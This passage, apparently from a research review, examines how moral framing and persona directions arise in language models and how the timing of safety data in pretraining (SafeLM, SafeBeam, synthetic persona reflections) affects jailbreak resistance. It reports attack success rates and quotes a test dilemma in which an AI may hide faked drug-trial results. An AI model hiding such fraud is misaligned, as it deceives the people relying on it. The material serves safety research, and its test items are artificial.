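Finally, they removed the four directions that captured most of the difference between framings, after making them perpendicular to the judgment direction. This reduced the effect by 82% at layer 20, compared with at most 23% for random sets of four directions. The model's verdict therefore depends on framing information separate from the "Yes" or "No" answer at that layer.

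The route from framing to verdict was also fairly specific to moral content. When the researchers used flattering and unflattering descriptions of food, music, places and weather, the cosine at layer 25 was 0.02. But on the output side, the moral framing direction aligned with all nine evaluative word pairs they tested, including "good" and "bad". This fits Liga and colleagues' finding that the same heads are used for moral and other kinds of judgment.

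### Whether the base model was answering

The evidence about the base model is weaker, because the patching and ablation results all come from the tuned model. Patching can't be scored the same way on the base model, because its verdicts on the two versions are almost identical, which would make the denominator of R close to zero. The claim that framing has no causal effect in the base model rests on the finding that changing the text didn't change the score.

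Changing the text is a valid causal test, but it measures only one output, and a base model may not respond to a question by answering it. The confidence intervals suggest that this was a problem, since they imply that the change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 across dilemmas in the base model and about 14 in the tuned one. The base model's preference for "Yes" or "No" barely moved in either direction, even though the versions of a dilemma can differ in narrator and most of their wording.

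*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) guards against this problem when comparing base and tuned models by counting a model as engaging with a multiple-choice question only if the option letters receive at least half of the total probability. Applying the same rule to "Yes" and "No" would show whether the Gemma base model was answering at all. Liga and colleagues used prompts that end in an unfinished phrase such as "is morally", which suit a base model better. This could explain why they found that base models do use moral content.

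It is also unclear what the probe detected. Its accuracy was at least 85% at every layer of both models, and high accuracy in the earliest layers often comes from word cues. In one dilemma, the man responsible for a mass killing narrates the sympathetic version, and a refugee boy threatened by the killing narrates the condemning one. A probe could separate the two versions by vocabulary or narrator even if the model did not represent the framing as moral.

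Starting a base model's prompt with sample conversations can turn it into a rudimentary assistant. Doing this with the Gemma base model would show whether these results conflict with the persona selection model. If its verdicts began to change with the framing, tuning would have selected an ability that already existed. If not, tuning probably built a new connection between framing and judgment.

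The effect of framing on tuned models is well established, since Konrad and colleagues found it in ten tuned models from three families. But they compared only one tuned model with its base version. They also tried to track the change during fine-tuning, which could have shown when it occurred, but a software mismatch prevented this.

### Why the steering dates disagree

Steering tests give very different dates for persona traits, harm and emotions. The tests differ in almost every respect:

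| | Persona traits | Harm | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 7B | CrystalCoder |
| Steering first works | 12.6B tokens (0.22%) | About 420B tokens (7%) or earlier | 68% of training |
| Source of the vector | Text the checkpoint wrote | Prompts the checkpoint read | Prompts the checkpoint read |
| How it was calculated | Difference of averages | Difference of averages | First principal component |
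| Model steered | The same checkpoint | The finished assistant | The same checkpoint, after tuning |
| Output scored | How strongly text shows the trait | How often the assistant refuses | How angry the reply is |
| Fine-tuning before the test | None | Full post-training of the assistant | Brief tuning on dialogues |

The two OLMo-3 results are the easiest to compare. Persona vectors extracted before 100 billion tokens of pretraining worked in the finished assistant, so the requirement that an early vector work there can't fully explain why harm appears later.

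The text used to compute the vectors probably matters more. The early harm directions partly reflected differences in wording and format between two datasets, whereas a persona vector comes from two sets of text that continue the same situations.

Instruction tuning also changes what the model outputs. A base model can write a malicious story, but assistant-style refusal comes largely from post-training. A harm direction that forms early in pretraining could represent harm well before there is any refusal mechanism for it to connect to.

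The dialogue tuning used by She and colleagues may have made anger harder to induce in CrystalCoder. The OLMo-3 results support this, since SFT weakened steering only for Impolite, and angry replies are usually impolite. But that effect can't explain why steering began to work at 68% of training.

These dates therefore don't show that models learn personas first, then harm, then emotions. To compare the three fairly, researchers could build all three kinds of vector from text that each OLMo-3 checkpoint generated, steer that checkpoint without tuning it, and score the results on a common scale.

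### Early formation and early intervention

Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that pretraining, especially its earliest stages, is the natural time to intervene on persona directions because they form so early. This argument also assumes that the data a model sees while a feature is forming have a more lasting influence than the data it sees later.

The opposite is also plausible. The earliest persona vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so later training may overwrite much of what early data contributed. A model that can't yet write a coherent sentence may also learn little from a paragraph of moral reasoning. Settling this requires experiments that vary when the data appear in training.

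Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, showed that changing the pretraining data can make a model safer. They scored web text for harmfulness and made several changes before training a model with 1.7 billion parameters, called SafeLM:

- They had a language model rewrite harmful documents with explanations of the risks, producing about 100 billion tokens.
- They turned the most harmful documents into conversations in which one speaker politely refuses, and then into educational articles about morality.
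- They inserted a special marker into harmful passages. During generation, a search method called SafeBeam discards candidate continuations that the model is most likely to follow with this marker.

Attempts to obtain harmful output succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. Maini and colleagues used the changed data from the start of pretraining, so this comparison can't show whether the timing mattered.

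### Changing the start time

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how the timing of safety data matters. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, they trained each model only on text classified as safe. They trained a fourth model only on such text throughout.

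| Test | Best starting point |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 20% to 60% |
| Tuned model, ordinary sampling | 20% to 60% |
| After further tuning on maths, ordinary sampling | About 20% |
| The same three tests with SafeBeam | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreaks, with SafeBeam | 20% to 60% |
| Separation of safe and harmful text by a probe | 0% |

The best starting point depended on how the researchers used the model. Under ordinary sampling, starting later often helped, and the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general facts first. SafeBeam depends on a strong association between harmful text and the marker, and a model has longer to learn that association if the marker appears from the start.

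The 20% starting point comes after 120 billion tokens, nearly ten times as many as OLMo-3 7B had been trained on when its persona vectors first worked. This delay did not hurt results under ordinary sampling, which suggests that, at least in that setting, safety data does not have to be introduced while such features are first forming.

This experiment doesn't separate timing from quantity, because a model that starts seeing safety data earlier also sees more of it. Sam and colleagues reply that more data did not consistently produce safer models. That is a good answer for the tests where a delayed start did best, but not for the probe or most of the SafeBeam results, where the model with the earliest start and the most safety data did best.

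### A synthetic persona from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled the quantity of data more carefully. They wrote a list of principles for the assistant, called a constitution, and had a language model use it to write short first-person reflections on pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about 10% of documents. Half of this text was harmful and half was benign. The reflections made up only 0.55% of the training tokens.

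The main comparison was between training on the reflections throughout pretraining, which the researchers call "token zero", and training on the same reflections only in midtraining, the final part of pretraining. All models then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations that express the same persona. The researchers ran the comparison with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion.

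| Test | Token-zero advantage, smaller model | Token-zero advantage, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in AI dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | About 7 points | 14 points |
| Resisting jailbreaks | None | None |

The dilemmas were not part of the training data. In one, an AI discovers that someone has faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and must choose whether to report the fraud or hide it so that patients can still get the drug. The larger token-zero model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the midtraining model and the models without reflections favoured learning and creativity.

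Another test suggests that some of these values came from pretraining. Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then measured how often the finished assistant cited it. The token-zero model still cited it 21% as often as it did after full SFT. A model without reflections never cited it, because it had no way to learn about the article.

This is the best evidence that data spread throughout pretraining can have more effect than the same data at the end, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the earliest stage. If the 3-billion-parameter model forms persona directions after as many tokens as OLMo-3 7B did, it saw about 97% of its reflections after that point. The advantage of starting at token zero could come from seeing reflections regularly over a long period, or from learning each one together with its document. The midtraining model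 learned the documents first and the reflections afterwards, when training also makes smaller changes to the weights.

Researchers could isolate the effect of timing by putting the same number of reflections into only the first fifth of pretraining, only the second fifth, and so on. They would need several training runs for each condition, because the published comparison doesn't measure how much results vary between pretraining seeds.

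### What later training can undo

Minder and colleagues interpret their results as support for the persona selection model, and conclude that post-training can't install values the model didn't learn in pretraining. Their experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, because it used only SFT for post-training. In OLMo-3, the main change in malice and sycophancy happened during DPO, which they didn't test. Their own results also show that post-training matters, since the token-zero advantage on the AI dilemmas appeared only when the SFT conversations matched the persona from pretraining.

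Further training on chemistry text made all the finished assistants worse at following the constitution and avoiding risky choices, but the token-zero models still did better than the others. On one set of direct harmful requests, though, the success rate of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and token-zero pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model, regardless of when it had first seen the reflections.
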